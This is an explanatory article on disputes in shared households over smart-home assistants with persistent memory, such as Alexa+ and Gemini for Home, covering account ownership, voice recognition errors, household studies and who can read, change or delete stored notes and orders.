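# Household Conflicts over Smart-Home Assistants with Memory and Agency

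## How one assistant serves several people

A smart-home assistant is software that people talk to through a speaker or display in the house. It answers questions, plays music, keeps lists and controls lights, locks and heating. Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant have done this for about a decade, mostly in response to short, fixed commands. Their successors, Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Both can store what a person tells them, use it weeks later and carry out multi-step tasks. The people in a home usually share one assistant but do not always want the same thing from it.

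Suppose two partners live together and share a smart-home assistant. One gives up meat and tells the assistant, "Remember that we eat vegetarian at home." Five weeks later, the other asks it to order dinner, and it orders a lentil curry. The second partner wanted chicken and now wants the note deleted. The first thought they had agreed on this and wants the note kept. The assistant has not malfunctioned, since it acted on an instruction from one of the people it serves.

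The couple is fictional, but Amazon documents the features that the story needs. Its launch post for Alexa+ (Amazon, 2025) describes a customer who loves pizza and has a vegetarian daughter and a gluten-free partner. The assistant can remember all three facts and use them to suggest a recipe or a restaurant. The post also lists food delivery through Grubhub and Uber Eats. Simulated conversations can show how a language model handles a conflict, but only observation in homes can show how often real couples quarrel over such a note.

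Amazon announced Alexa+ on 26 February 2025. By July 2026 all customers in the United States and Canada could use it, and eight more countries had early access, a trial stage before general release. Alexa+ reached India in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to India with Hindi support, free early access*, and Japan on 29 October, according to Mynavi News' *生成AI搭載「Alexa+」が日本上陸。プライム会員は追加料金なし、PCブラウザにも対応* (2026). Kattukaran (2025), Google's product chief for the home, announced Gemini for Home on 20 August 2025 in *Gemini for Home*. Early access began in the United States at the end of October, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Early Access To Gemini For Home Voice Assistant* (2025) reported. By August 2026 Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* listed 20 countries and ten languages. The product was still in early access in December,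 according to Grush (2026) in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*. Google will retire Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, so people who want to keep talking to Google's speakers will have to use Gemini.

### Principals, account owners and profiles

A principal is a person on whose behalf the assistant acts and whose instructions it should follow. The term comes from law and economics, where a principal engages an agent to do something. The partners in the dinner story are equal principals, meaning that neither has agreed authority over the other. Housemates are normally equal principals too, but a parent and a six-year-old are not. Muses-Bench, a benchmark that tests language models on users who disagree, formally models the idea of several principals.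 Google plainly intends its assistant to have more than one, since Kattukaran promises help for every member of the household, as well as visitors and guests.

The account owner is the person whose company account holds the devices, whatever their standing in the household. Much depends on that account. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Amazon associates requests with the account, and people replay or delete old recordings through its settings. On Google's speakers, when a guest or someone without a voice profile asks for music, the assistant uses the default music service of the first person who set up voice recognition on the device. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* identifies that person as the user who set up the device and linked their voice. In the Google Assistant era, Android Central similarly reported that only the primary user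 had administrator-level control over settings.

None of this depends on who has authority at home. Setting up a speaker takes about twenty minutes, and anyone in the household might do it. A nineteen-year-old may set one up for her parents. One of four housemates on the same lease may do it because he already pays for Amazon Prime, which includes Alexa+. In the United States, Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month without Prime. The housemate then owns the account that all four use. If two of them disagree about what the assistant should remember, he has more technical control than the others but no better claim to decide.

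Other members of the household can each have a profile, a record for one person inside a shared account, which the assistant uses to personalise its responses. In Amazon's instructions, *Help a Family Member Create an Alexa Voice ID*, the family member opens the Alexa app, signs in with the account that will hold the new voice ID, and picks or creates a profile there. A profile lets the assistant tell people apart but does not make them joint owners of the account.

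Persistent memory is information that the assistant keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones. Shared memory is persistent memory that the assistant can use when it serves more than one person. A typical item is "we eat vegetarian at home". Agency is the assistant's ability to carry out tasks with several steps, such as booking, buying or creating a routine. In an example from Amazon's launch post, Alexa+ finds a repair service on the web for a broken oven, arranges the visit and reports back afterwards, without needing supervision.

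### One request in five steps

In the earlier example, the partner who comes home late says, "Order us something for dinner." An Echo speaker listens for its wake word, usually "Alexa". When it detects the word, it streams a recording to Amazon's servers, which check for the wake word again and turn the speech into text. The rest of the process has roughly five steps. They are simplified to keep different disputes separate, and either product may divide the work differently.

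The assistant has to estimate who is speaking. This is the first step in attribution, which means linking a request or a stored fact to the person it came from or concerns. The dispute at this step is about who asked. If the assistant mistakes the hungry partner for the vegetarian one, it will personalise the order for the wrong person and may record it under the wrong name. Speakers are harder to identify in a conversation than in single commands. Amazon turns on "Follow Up Mode" for people who join Alexa+, so that they can continue without repeating the wake word, and Google offers a similar setting. Someone else in the kitchen can then cut in ("no, not Indian again"), so a single request may include two people's speech.

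Next the assistant retrieves stored information that seems relevant, and finds the note from March. The partners can disagree about whether a note that one of them dictated should be available when the other asks for something. That calls for an access rule, which sets who may read, change or delete a stored item, or use an account. Attribution matters again, because the person who supplied a fact is often not the person it concerns. In Amazon's pizza example, one speaker supplies the diets of two other people. Google's speakers have used saved facts about people since May 2026, and the release notes give the example "our nanny's name is Alice" (Google, 2026). Once someone saves that in the Google Home app, the speaker can use it to answer whether the nanny has arrived, though Alice may have had no say in whether it was saved or used.

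The assistant then chooses an action, and the conflict at this stage is about whose preference it should apply. A precedence rule decides whose instruction prevails when two conflict. It may favor the person asking now or the one who gave the standing instruction. An aggregation rule combines several people's preferences into one choice, and for dinner it might pick a restaurant that serves both lentils and chicken. The assistant can also ask. Google's October 2025 launch post, *Gemini for Home*, describes a user asking Gemini to add the ingredients for pad thai to a shopping list, and Gemini asking about dietary restrictions or portion sizes. Asking is sensible, but the answer will come from whoever is near the speaker.

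When the assistant carries out an action, it spends money or changes something in the house, so the dispute becomes about who may make that decision for the household. A bad suggestion costs nothing unless someone accepts it, but an order the assistant has placed costs thirty pounds. Business Standard notes that Alexa+ can ask for confirmation before it places an order. Asking the hungry partner to confirm lets them correct a misheard dish, but it doesn't give a say to the other partner, who is asleep and whose card may be the one on the account.

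Finally, the assistant may store something new, such as the restaurant, the time, or the fact that someone in the flat does want chicken. The partners can disagree about whether it should keep that information, under whose name, and who may delete it. The assistant can retrieve whatever it stores the next time anyone asks about food, so a mistake made tonight can affect later answers.

### How the assistant estimates who is speaking

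Speaker recognition is software that estimates which enrolled person is talking. Amazon calls it voice ID and Google calls it Voice Match. It differs from speech recognition, which works out what words were said.

People first enrol their voices. A person can say "Alexa, learn my voice", and Amazon then builds an acoustic model in the cloud from recordings of that voice, according to AARP. Google does much the same for up to six people in a home, according to its *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*. Google keeps active models in the person's Google account and on their devices, and a model expires after 12 months of inactivity.

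In modern systems such a model is usually a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that a neural network computes from the sound. Training adjusts the network so that it produces similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. Amazon Science describes vectors like these for face recognition on the company's Echo Show displays. This is a fair analogy for voices, but it doesn't describe how voice ID works.

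When somebody makes a request, the software computes a fresh vector *x* from it and compares *x* with the enrolled vector *e* of each person. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

*s* = (*x* · *e*) / (|*x*| |*e*|)

The score is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. If the best score reaches a set threshold, the software attributes the request to the person with that score. Otherwise, it treats the speaker as unknown, and Google's devices handle the request as a guest query without personal results.

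Suppose the threshold for a voice match is 0.70. On an ordinary day the vegetarian partner scores 0.82 against her own enrolled vector, and the assistant recognises her. With a cold and the tap running she scores 0.66, and the assistant treats her as a guest, which is called a false rejection. Her visiting sister, who is not enrolled, scores 0.73 against the same vector and hears the partner's calendar, which is a false acceptance. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would reject the sister, but it would also reject the partner whenever she scores 0.72. Lowering it would recognise the partner more often, but it would also let more people pass as her. As long as the scores of the right person and the wrong person overlap, no threshold removes both errors. A higher threshold also only partly prevents confusion between two enrolled people, because one partner's voice can score well above it against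 the other's vector.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A false acceptance hardly matters for a playlist, but it matters more for a calendar or a purchase. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* describes an option to limit orders to household members whom Alexa recognises. Google warned on a 2024 help page that someone who sounds like the user might be able to reach personal results, for instance to send an email or see the calendar. The warning does not appear in *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*, the help page that Google had online in August 2026, but its absence is not evidence that the error no longer occurs. False rejection can also cause problems. If Google's assistant does not recognise a housemate, it may play YouTube videos from the account of whoever set up the device.

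Neither Google's help pages on Voice Match nor Amazon's page on voice ID gives a threshold or an error rate, so the following figures are only illustrative. If a household makes 40 requests a day and the software assigns 3% of them to the wrong person, there will be 36 errors in 1,200 requests over 30 days. Most of these have no lasting effect beyond playing the wrong song. But if the assistant stores a preference from one in ten of them, it gains an average of 3.6 false preferences a month, or about 43 after a year if nobody deletes them. Each is a preference that someone in the household did express, but the assistant stored it under another person. With an error rate of 1%, the monthly figure falls to about one, so the total depends heavily on the guesses for the error rate and the share of errors stored. Whatever the numbers, the errors accumulate once the assistant has persistent memory.

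Better recognition would reduce that total, but it would not have helped the couple with the curry. An assistant that knew who dictated the note and who was asking for dinner would still need a rule for choosing between them.

### Commands that end and preferences that stay

When one partner tells the assistant to turn off the lamp, the full effect is immediate and visible to anyone in the room. If the other partner was reading, she objects and turns it back on. The disagreement lasts ten seconds, and both people know what caused it.

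An assistant may store a preference that one person voiced while the person it affects was out. It can then apply that preference weeks later, perhaps when the person who voiced it is out, and again the week after. Anyone who wants to undo it has to suspect that a stored preference caused the result, find it, and have permission to delete it.

Automations fall somewhere in between. Google's launch post gives the example of a single request that turns on the porch lights and locks the front door every day at sunset. That request affects the whole household, but people notice the effect because it is regular and the door locks by itself. A dietary preference is harder to notice because it affects only answers about food, and then only as a suggestion that the assistant might have made anyway.

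An assistant can also remember something without being asked to. According to Amazon's FAQs, if a customer mentions in conversation that they like Thai food, Alexa may remember this and consider it when recommending restaurants. Neither partner decided to store the preference, and the partner who hadn't mentioned it had no chance to object. Amazon also says it may keep remembered preferences after a customer deletes the recordings and transcripts, so one partner could clear the entire voice history and still get recommendations based on the other's tastes.

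## What household studies found about sharing an assistant

Researchers have interviewed, surveyed and observed households that share their devices. Most of the studies relevant to the dinner dispute date from 2018 to 2021, before Alexa+ and Gemini for Home existed. The people in them had connected lights, locks and cameras, and speakers that carried out short commands, so the product descriptions are out of date. The findings about people who share one system are less dated, though some of them depend on how little the older devices stored.

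### Whoever sets it up has more control

One person in a home often chooses the devices, sets up the accounts and fixes whatever breaks. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) found that technically skilled members of a household have an advantage over the rest. According to the summary in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019), they can use more of the devices' functions, see more of what devices and people are doing, and stop others from using things, though the person responsible may not intend this. For example, when somebody replaces an old thermostat that anyone in the house could adjust with a connected model, the people without the app may no longer be able to change the heating.

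Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the person who introduces new functions the pilot user and everyone else passenger users. They surveyed people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to learn how common this arrangement is. They note that pilot users often end up with more control over the devices than the people they live with. The doctoral thesis *Resisting or Embracing the Smart Home?* draws on home tours and interviews with 26 people in 15 households. In those households, men did most of the work of installing and managing the technology. If that pattern is common, the man will usually be the account owner when a man and a woman live together as a couple, even though they never agreed to give him the final say.

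The same gap exists with smart speakers. In *Owning and sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed ten people who lived with a smart speaker and nine who visited homes with one. Residents who had not set up the account still thought of the speaker as theirs but lacked the account owner's controls.

In one household in Zeng and Roesner's study, a woman gave her husband the privileges of a child in the researchers' app because he had caused confusion during the setup by accidentally pairing some devices several times. This stopped him from changing the rooms or the permissions. She was trying to prevent accidents, but one of two equal principals had decided what the other could change. Newer systems can have the same effect without anyone choosing it. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) examines how people control their smart homes. The conference talk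 on the paper quotes a participant whose wife cannot change a routine that the participant added in one manufacturer's app.

The installer's advantage is the older finding most likely to carry over to the new assistants, because they also depend on an account that somebody has to set up. It may matter more with them, because the account owner might delete something the assistant remembered about both partners without the other finding out.

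### Trust in place of permissions

Software permissions could in principle even out control between the installer and everyone else. Zeng and Roesner tested this with an app that controlled home devices through Samsung's SmartThings platform. An administrator could give each member a role (administrator, child or guest) and choose who might use each device. Another setting let people operate a device only when they were at home or near the device, which the app checked with small Bluetooth beacons. The app could also let a restricted person use a device when someone with permission was nearby or approved a request sent by the app. When a device changed state, the app showed a notification of the change and, where possible, who or what had caused it.

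Seven households in the Seattle area, with 19 active participants, used the app for three to four weeks between October 2018 and January 2019. They included couples, roommates and families with children. The researchers interviewed each household at the start and end, and logged how people used the settings.

Most households tried the restrictions in the first few days and then settled on the least restrictive option. Only one household, of three roommates, kept restricting devices, letting each roommate control only the lights in her own bedroom. One roommate called this "comforting", though none of them ever tried to switch another's lights.

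People most often left the permissions open because they trusted each other. Both partners in one couple wanted to be able to do anything at any time, and neither worried about the other. Restrictions were also inconvenient, since people more often wanted to switch off a forgotten light from elsewhere than to stop someone else from doing so.

The settings also took a lot of work to configure. The app first offered three location options for each device. When participants asked for separate settings for each person, it offered three options per person for each device. For three users in a home with 14 devices, as one household had, that makes 126 options instead of 42. One mother liked the idea of restrictions in her first interview but never set any up, and said afterwards that "you have to think it through".

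The people Meng and colleagues interviewed also relied on courtesy. They described a kind of smart-speaker etiquette, based on trust, that limited how people behaved around the device.

These results come mostly from households that got on well. Zeng and Roesner recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in smart homes, and every participant had to agree to take part. They interviewed household members together, and note that this may have kept people from mentioning conflicts. The devices were mainly lights and sensors, which few participants considered sensitive. Their Seattle study is therefore good evidence that cooperative people will not spend much time configuring permissions for lights, but much weaker evidence that they have no disagreements. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) began instead with one-to-one interviews with 13 people in shared American homes, and found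 smart-home devices too inflexible for the different relationships within a household.

It is uncertain whether trust would work as well for an assistant with persistent memory. In the study's small apartments, people could hear their housemates moving around and see when a lamp was on in the next room, so they rarely learned anything new from the notifications. Courtesy is easier to keep up when everyone can see what happened. Housemates can't see or hear a stored preference, so two considerate people can still get a dinner that one of them didn't want.

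The study offers only a little evidence on whether people need to know who or what caused a change. The app received no data from SmartThings on whether a change came from an automation or from someone pressing a switch, so the notification listed both as possible causes. No participant mentioned needing to know more. When a lamp changes in a small apartment, people can usually just ask each other. Music was more confusing, and one couple had accidentally changed what their Amazon Echo was playing from outside the room or the house because they had lost track of whose phone or Spotify account it was using. With an assistant that orders food, the same kind of mistake could involve money.

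The Echo also let anyone who spoke to it bypass the app's rules, because SmartThings gave voice assistants unrestricted access to the devices. One woman used this to let her mother-in-law control the house without installing the app. She also wanted the Echo to recognise voices so she could apply rules to her youngest son, who had no phone. Speaker recognition could now support such rules, though it makes mistakes and somebody would still have to set the rules up.

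### What people allow depends on who asks and for what

People who give a partner full access may still limit what others can do. The woman who had restricted her husband trusted her nanny with the children, but saw no reason for the nanny to control the lights from her own home.

He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, looked for such distinctions in an online survey of 425 people in the United States. Each respondent considered one of 22 capabilities, each a specific action on a specific device, such as ordering something through a voice assistant or deleting a smart lock's activity log. Respondents said whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be able to do it always, sometimes or never.

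Answers differed sharply by task, even for a single device. Averaged over the six relationships, 32.5% of respondents would never let the person play music on the voice assistant, while 59.7% would never let the person order online. The relationship mattered just as much. For a teenager, 5.3% would always allow ordering and 73.7% would sometimes allow it, but 94.7% would never let the 8-year-old order. Most respondents (84.2%) accepted an order from someone other than a spouse if the homeowner had explicitly agreed to it.

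Averaged over all the capabilities, 93.5% of respondents said a spouse should always have access, usually citing complete trust and equality in marriage. The main exception was deleting the lock's log, which only 68.4% would always allow a spouse to do. Some respondents thought nobody should be able to delete it, and He and colleagues propose that as a default.

These figures are rough. The 425 respondents were divided among 22 capabilities, or about 19 for each, so one person could move a percentage by about five points. The questions were also hypothetical, and some respondents had never used such devices. In their first interviews, the Seattle participants described restrictions they wanted, but they then mostly did without them. Surveys of this kind probably overstate how many permissions people will set, which makes a product's default settings more important.

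The general pattern should still apply to assistants with agency. A household will probably want a stricter rule for a thirty-pound order than for a song, whichever assistant carries it out. But people have less direct experience with purchases than the survey might suggest. The interview study *More than Smart Speakers* found that people made little use of voice shopping because of security and privacy concerns, so researchers had few chances to see housemates argue about orders an older speaker had placed.

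The answers about the lock's log are harder to apply to an assistant's memory. The log is the survey's closest equivalent to persistent memory, since it is a device's record of what people in the house did. But its purpose is security, and a log that anyone can erase is a poor guard against burglars or dishonest visitors. An assistant's note that somebody eats no meat has no security purpose, and the person it describes has a claim to delete it that no one has over the record of a front door. Respondents who wanted to preserve the log might well have answered differently about such a note.

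The survey also left out the hardest case, in which users with equal authority disagree. It did not ask about housemates, and it asked each respondent which permissions to grant other people, as if the respondent were in charge. Near-universal access for spouses lets the assistant obey either partner but doesn't establish whose instructions take precedence when they conflict.

### Fear of housemates as well as companies

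People who trust their partners to control the lights may be more guarded about what they say to a speaker. Huang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 21 households about the privacy risks of shared speakers for *Amazon vs. My Brother* (2020). According to LERSSE, the researchers' laboratory, participants worried mainly about housemates seeing personal information they shouldn't and about unauthorized people using the device. Their main concern about risks from outside the home was what the company did with the data it collected.

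They dealt with both kinds of risk in much the same all-or-nothing way, which the researchers took as a sign that people lacked effective means of managing them. This works badly between housemates, because a person can avoid a company's speaker by not buying one but will find it harder to avoid a speaker that a housemate has already put in the kitchen.

Some of the fears were mistaken. *Hey Google, are my housemates using my smart speaker?*, a University of British Columbia news report on the study, describes a participant who worried that a relative could redial a number on the speaker, which had no such feature. People who understood less about how the speakers worked also tended to worry mainly about their housemates. The interviews therefore give a good picture of what worries people, but not of how often housemates pry.

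No participant in the Seattle study reported that the notifications affected their sense of privacy, even though the notifications showed what others in the house were doing. The difference in devices may explain much of this, because a message that the hall light is on reveals less than a calendar or a list of calls. The interviews also differed. Huang's study had 26 participants from 21 households, so at least 16 households had only one participant, who could probably speak more freely than someone sitting beside a partner.

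Older speakers kept a lot of what people told them. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, using randomly selected recordings of their own past requests. But people generally heard a stored recording only if they looked for it in the account's history. An assistant with shared memory can use one person's information in an answer to someone else, who may not have been looking for it. The fear of housemates should therefore carry over to these assistants, and it may be justified for some people who were mistaken about their old speaker.

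### Families and other people who share an AI account

Chatbots offer a closer comparison than lights or early speakers, because they keep a written history that everyone on a shared account may be able to read. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on assistants that were designed around one user but came to involve other people. The search covered work from January 2022 to September 2026 and identified 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026.

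One of these, published in 2025, examined how parents and children share generative AI. Parents could see their children's prompts and histories. They inspected the histories, screened prompts, and required permission or supervised use, and the children lost some control over their own conversations. The review's proposals for families include separate profiles, supervision options, and notifications about what children use and disclose. These suit a parent with an eight-year-old, because the parent has authority over the child, but between partners, one person's power to supervise the other is part of the problem.

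Another study in the review, from 2026, is more relevant to equal principals. It looked at people who share a chatbot account, some of them to split the cost of a subscription. Because others might read their conversations, they left out sensitive details, reworded prompts, deleted histories, moved to private accounts or stopped using the shared one. Some members used the history to check whether others were keeping to the rules. Private prompts about a disagreement could later be used in a confrontation between the people involved. In the dinner couple's case, if one partner asks the assistant how to tell the other that she is tired of lentils, the other may see the question and they may argue about it.

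This is the strongest evidence in the review that a visible memory changes how people treat one another. But it concerns written chats, and the people sharing an account could be family, friends, colleagues or strangers. People who live together have more chances to talk a problem through, but also more reason to care what the others find out.

Research on households remains a small part of the field. Chen and colleagues identified 118 distinct cases of risk in the 58 studies, but only six were set in households or families, compared with 31 in businesses and other organisations. They class 94 of the 118 as empirical, but that category includes benchmarks and laboratory experiments as well as interviews, so researchers did not necessarily observe these problems in somebody's home. They also caution that the numbers measure what researchers have written about, not how often a problem occurs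 or how serious it is. Because the review included only studies that identified a risk, it also can't show how many families share an assistant without trouble.

The review does not mention Alexa+ or Gemini for Home in its account of household use. It covers academic research but not industry reports, so it does not show whether anyone has studied the two products in shared homes. The interviews and field tests from 2018 to 2021 predate both products.

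The largest uncertainty is how two people would argue about a preference that the assistant inferred and neither of them stated. The older studies give little idea of this. People who shared a chatbot account could often protect themselves because they knew what they had typed and could delete it. Someone talking to a speaker while cooking cannot reword a sentence after saying it. If the assistant concludes from several such conversations that the household likes Thai food, the conclusion may not match anything anyone remembers saying.

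## Alexa+: memory and orders on a shared account

Alexa+ may have learned that the dinner couple eat vegetarian from a note one of them dictated or from a conversation about recipes. The source determines where they should look to find out why it ordered lentils. Amazon describes these features across about two dozen help pages and has no single page on who in a household controls what. The pages document how Amazon intends the product to work, which is weaker evidence than watching a household use it.

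### Notes that anyone at the speaker can hear

Alexa+ has a feature called Remember This for deliberately storing information. When someone says "Remember my friend's birthday", Alexa+ makes a note. According to Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+*, there is no limit on the number of notes. People can retrieve them by topic ("What did I tell you about the Seattle Seahawks?") or by time ("What did I ask you to remember last week?"). To correct a note, such as a son's shoe size in Amazon's example, they ask for the information and then tell Alexa to change it.

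Amazon says the notes are available to anyone using a supported device logged into the account. Read literally, that includes a partner, a child, a cleaner and a dinner guest. In its general FAQs, Amazon says more cautiously that notes "may be accessible" to anyone using the customer's devices. Neither version mentions voice ID or a way to make a note private.

Amazon explains how to change a note but not who is allowed to. The procedure starts with hearing the note, which anyone can do, so another member of the household can probably change it too. Amazon doesn't mention any alert to the person who dictated the note.

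Removing a note requires the Alexa app. According to Amazon's *Manage Remember This with Alexa+*, users open the privacy menu and swipe a note to archive it, or select "Archive All". Archiving usually means hiding something without deleting it, and Amazon does not explain whether a customer can permanently delete a note or whether an archived note can still affect answers. If everyone's notes are in one list, "Archive All" would presumably archive the whole household's notes.

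Amazon is more explicit about notes, a different feature with a confusingly similar name. Echo devices with a screen can show notes for the household, and Amazon's *Notes on Your Echo Devices with a Screen* states that anyone with access to the device can see and delete them.

Pooling memories on a shared account has advantages. *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* (Gerut, 2025) describes Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices, coming home at ten at night and asking his family of six whether anyone has fed the dog. A record of the feeding is useful only if whoever comes home can hear it. According to *Amazon's big plan to beat ChatGPT* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amazon wants Alexa to remember things as a close friend or relative would. But a relative who knows about a surprise party usually knows whom not to tell, and Amazon describes no similar ability for Remember This.

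### A health note, a present and two diets

Suppose a woman tells the kitchen speaker, "Remember that I take my antidepressant at nine." Under Amazon's rule, her housemate could hear this by asking what Alexa remembers about medicine. He might also hear it by accident if he looks for his own note by asking, "What did I ask you to remember last week?" Alexa+ would have to identify the speaker, and Amazon does not say whether Alexa+ limits the answer to that person's notes. Archiving the note after he has heard it would not help her.

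A reminder would be no more private, because everyone in the household can see tasks and reminders, according to Amazon's *Managing Reminders and Tasks with Alexa+*, which lists "What are John's reminders?" as a sample question. People with a voice ID can set personal reminders that go only to their own phone. This keeps the kitchen speaker from announcing the pills at nine, but apparently doesn't keep the reminder off the shared list. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use*, last updated in May 2026, advises customers not to share sensitive personal data with Alexa if they don't want Amazon to use it. Although this advice is about Amazon, following it also keeps the information from housemates.

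A gift plan such as "Remember that I'm getting Dana the green bike" has to stay secret from one person, and only until her birthday. The Remember This feature has no documented setting for hiding a note from one person or for hiding it until a certain date. One of Amazon's own sample questions is "What do you remember about my mom's birthday party?", and if the mother lives in the house, she can ask about her party too. Amazon also says it may use notes to personalise the service, so Dana might get a hint just by asking about bicycles, though Amazon has not documented whether Alexa+ would do this.

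Food preferences can conflict even when neither partner minds the other hearing them. One partner might say, "Remember that I don't eat meat," and the other, "Remember that I want chicken twice a week." These notes contradict each other unless Alexa+ records who made each one. Amazon does not say whether it does, or which note takes precedence when someone orders dinner for both. Alexa+ might follow the newer note, follow the preference of whoever is ordering, or ask.

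The couple's actual note, "we eat vegetarian at home", is worse because it describes both of them. The partner who wants chicken could ask Alexa what it remembers about dinner and have the note changed to "we eat anything". The vegetarian partner could then change it back, and nothing in Amazon's instructions rules out their doing this repeatedly.

### Preferences learned in conversation

Alexa+ also builds up preferences that nobody asked it to store. Under the heading "Continuous Learning", Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* explains that Alexa asks questions to get to know the customer, then uses what it learns about diet or favourite teams. Alexa also learns from corrections, so a person who asks for "Hello" and gets the wrong song needs to say only once whether they meant Adele's or Lionel Richie's. If two people in a household mean different songs, one person's correction could cause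 Alexa to play the wrong song for the other. Amazon doesn't say whether it stores the correction for the speaker's profile or for the whole account.

Amazon's descriptions of this kind of memory are also hard to reconcile. On the same page, Amazon says that Alexa can remember details of earlier conversations "when specifically asked", but in the Thai food example from the FAQs, the customer only mentions a preference. These may be separate functions, but a customer still can't easily tell whether Alexa will remember a passing remark.

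Customers have some control over the preferences that affect shopping. On Amazon's About You page, they can view, edit or remove the details behind their recommendations. They can also ask the assistant in Amazon's store, "What do you know about me?" Some of those details come from conversations at home. In Amazon's example, a customer tells an Echo Show about feeding a sourdough starter, and the store can then suggest flour.

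Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* explains that the assistant keeps context for the profile a customer is logged into and carries it between the store and Echo devices. On a phone, it is easy to tell which profile that is. But two people cooking together don't log into the kitchen speaker, so Alexa+ presumably has to match each remark to a profile by voice. Amazon does not say which profile it uses if voice recognition fails.

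People edit their interests for news briefings elsewhere, under "Your Profile & Family" in the Alexa app, according to Amazon's *How to Personalize Your Daily Briefing with Alexa+*. None of these pages describes a single list of everything Alexa+ has learned. A partner trying to trace the lentils could check the notes, About You and the record of past requests, and still not find a preference Alexa+ had inferred.

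### Request history and a setting that affects everyone

Review Alexa History, the record of past requests, holds voice recordings, transcripts, typed requests and Alexa's responses. Amazon ties it to the account and lets customers open it through the Alexa app, a website or an Echo Show. Amazon does not say whether the Echo Show requires a passcode first, which matters if the device is in a shared kitchen. Customers can use the history to see what Alexa misheard, but Amazon describes only how to delete a transcript, not how to correct it.

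An Amazon description written before Alexa+ says that customers could sort their recordings by profile. Sorting makes it easier for people to find and delete their own requests, but it also makes a partner's requests just as easy to go through.

Customers can delete requests themselves or have Amazon delete them automatically after 3 or 18 months. They can also choose to save no recordings, in which case Amazon keeps the transcripts and typed requests for 30 days after the last interaction in a conversation. If they choose this, Amazon also deletes the voice IDs associated with the account, and speaker recognition stops working.

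One partner can turn off recordings for good reasons and leave the other without the personal calendar and music that depend on Alexa recognising their voice. Automatic deletion may eventually have the same effect, because it can remove the recordings Amazon used to build a voice ID. The settings Amazon describes don't let two people on one account make different choices about recordings.

Voice requests can't delete voice history with Alexa+, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*. On the original Alexa, people could say "Delete everything I said today" once somebody had enabled the feature in the app. The change stops a visitor from wiping the history by talking to the speaker, but it also means that a housemate without access to the app or the website has to ask someone else to remove an embarrassing request.

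After someone deletes the history, Amazon may still keep remembered preferences, Remember This notes, and records of what Alexa did and which products people searched for. If someone taps the thumbs-down icon on an answer, Amazon keeps a copy of the transcript with the feedback. Alexa may continue to personalise responses using data that is still being deleted. People can also delete an uploaded document, but Amazon may retain text or summaries extracted from it.

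A separate log covers connected lights, locks and other devices. Customers can view the latest 30 days, and Amazon suggests using the log to understand how household members use the devices. Clearing the voice history can still leave a record of when the lights went on.

### A ten-year-old asks about recent orders

Users can also ask about the account's Amazon orders by voice. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists sample questions such as "Where's my stuff?" and "When did I last order [product]?" and states no restriction on who can ask them. It covers cancelling an order but not hiding one from spoken answers or deleting its record.

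In Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday*, Amanda Caswell writes that her 10-year-old son said "Show recent orders" a few weeks before his birthday. Alexa+ displayed the presents she had bought and then read the orders aloud, including a football jersey he had wanted, without asking for a password or code.

This probably happened around August 2025. The article links to a story about the upcoming release of ChatGPT-5, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that month. The link is weak evidence for the date, but he had wanted the jersey since June, which also fits a summer incident.

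Caswell recommends setting up voice profiles but doesn't say whether her family had done so. She writes that Alexa doesn't distinguish between the people asking. That would be true in a home where nobody had set up a profile, and also in one where profiles didn't affect how Alexa answered questions about orders.

It is doubtful that enrolling the family's voices would have saved the surprise. The only shopping benefit Amazon lists for voice ID is a limit on who can place orders, and the boy was not trying to buy anything. The steps in Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* also deal only with placing orders. Amazon may use voice ID to restrict order history, but it doesn't document this.

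Caswell's other suggestions have the same weakness. A code for voice purchases protects the parent's money but doesn't keep the present secret. She also advises turning off product titles in shopping notifications. The Ambient lists options for delivery updates, return updates and items in the basket that might be gifts. These settings might have stopped Alexa+ from announcing that the jersey was out for delivery, but the boy asked for the orders directly. The problem also predates Alexa+. GearBrain warned that the original Alexa could reveal a present to anyone who asked about deliveries.

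A parent could turn on Amazon Kids, a restricted mode for children, but Amazon says this gives the children's version to everyone who uses the device. The parent could instead set up a voice ID for the child, but if Alexa fails to recognise the child's voice, it doesn't apply the parental controls. Amazon also doesn't specifically say that Amazon Kids hides the parents' orders.

The evidence here is one first-person report by a consumer-advice journalist. It shows that Alexa+ could reveal a family's orders to a child, but not how often that happens. The case is also morally simple, since a mother needs nobody's agreement to hide a present from her son. Between partners, the same spoken question could reveal a purchase that one of them had a right to keep private, and parental controls would not apply.

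### One account or two

Amazon prefers that each adult in an Amazon Family, a group that shares Prime benefits, upgrade their own account to Alexa+. Alternatively, the household can put all its devices on one account and create a profile there for each person. This involves resetting every device to factory settings and registering it again. To save work, Amazon suggests choosing the account that already has the most devices and routines. But this gives the account to the person who installed everything, and the household studies found that this person tends to have more control already.

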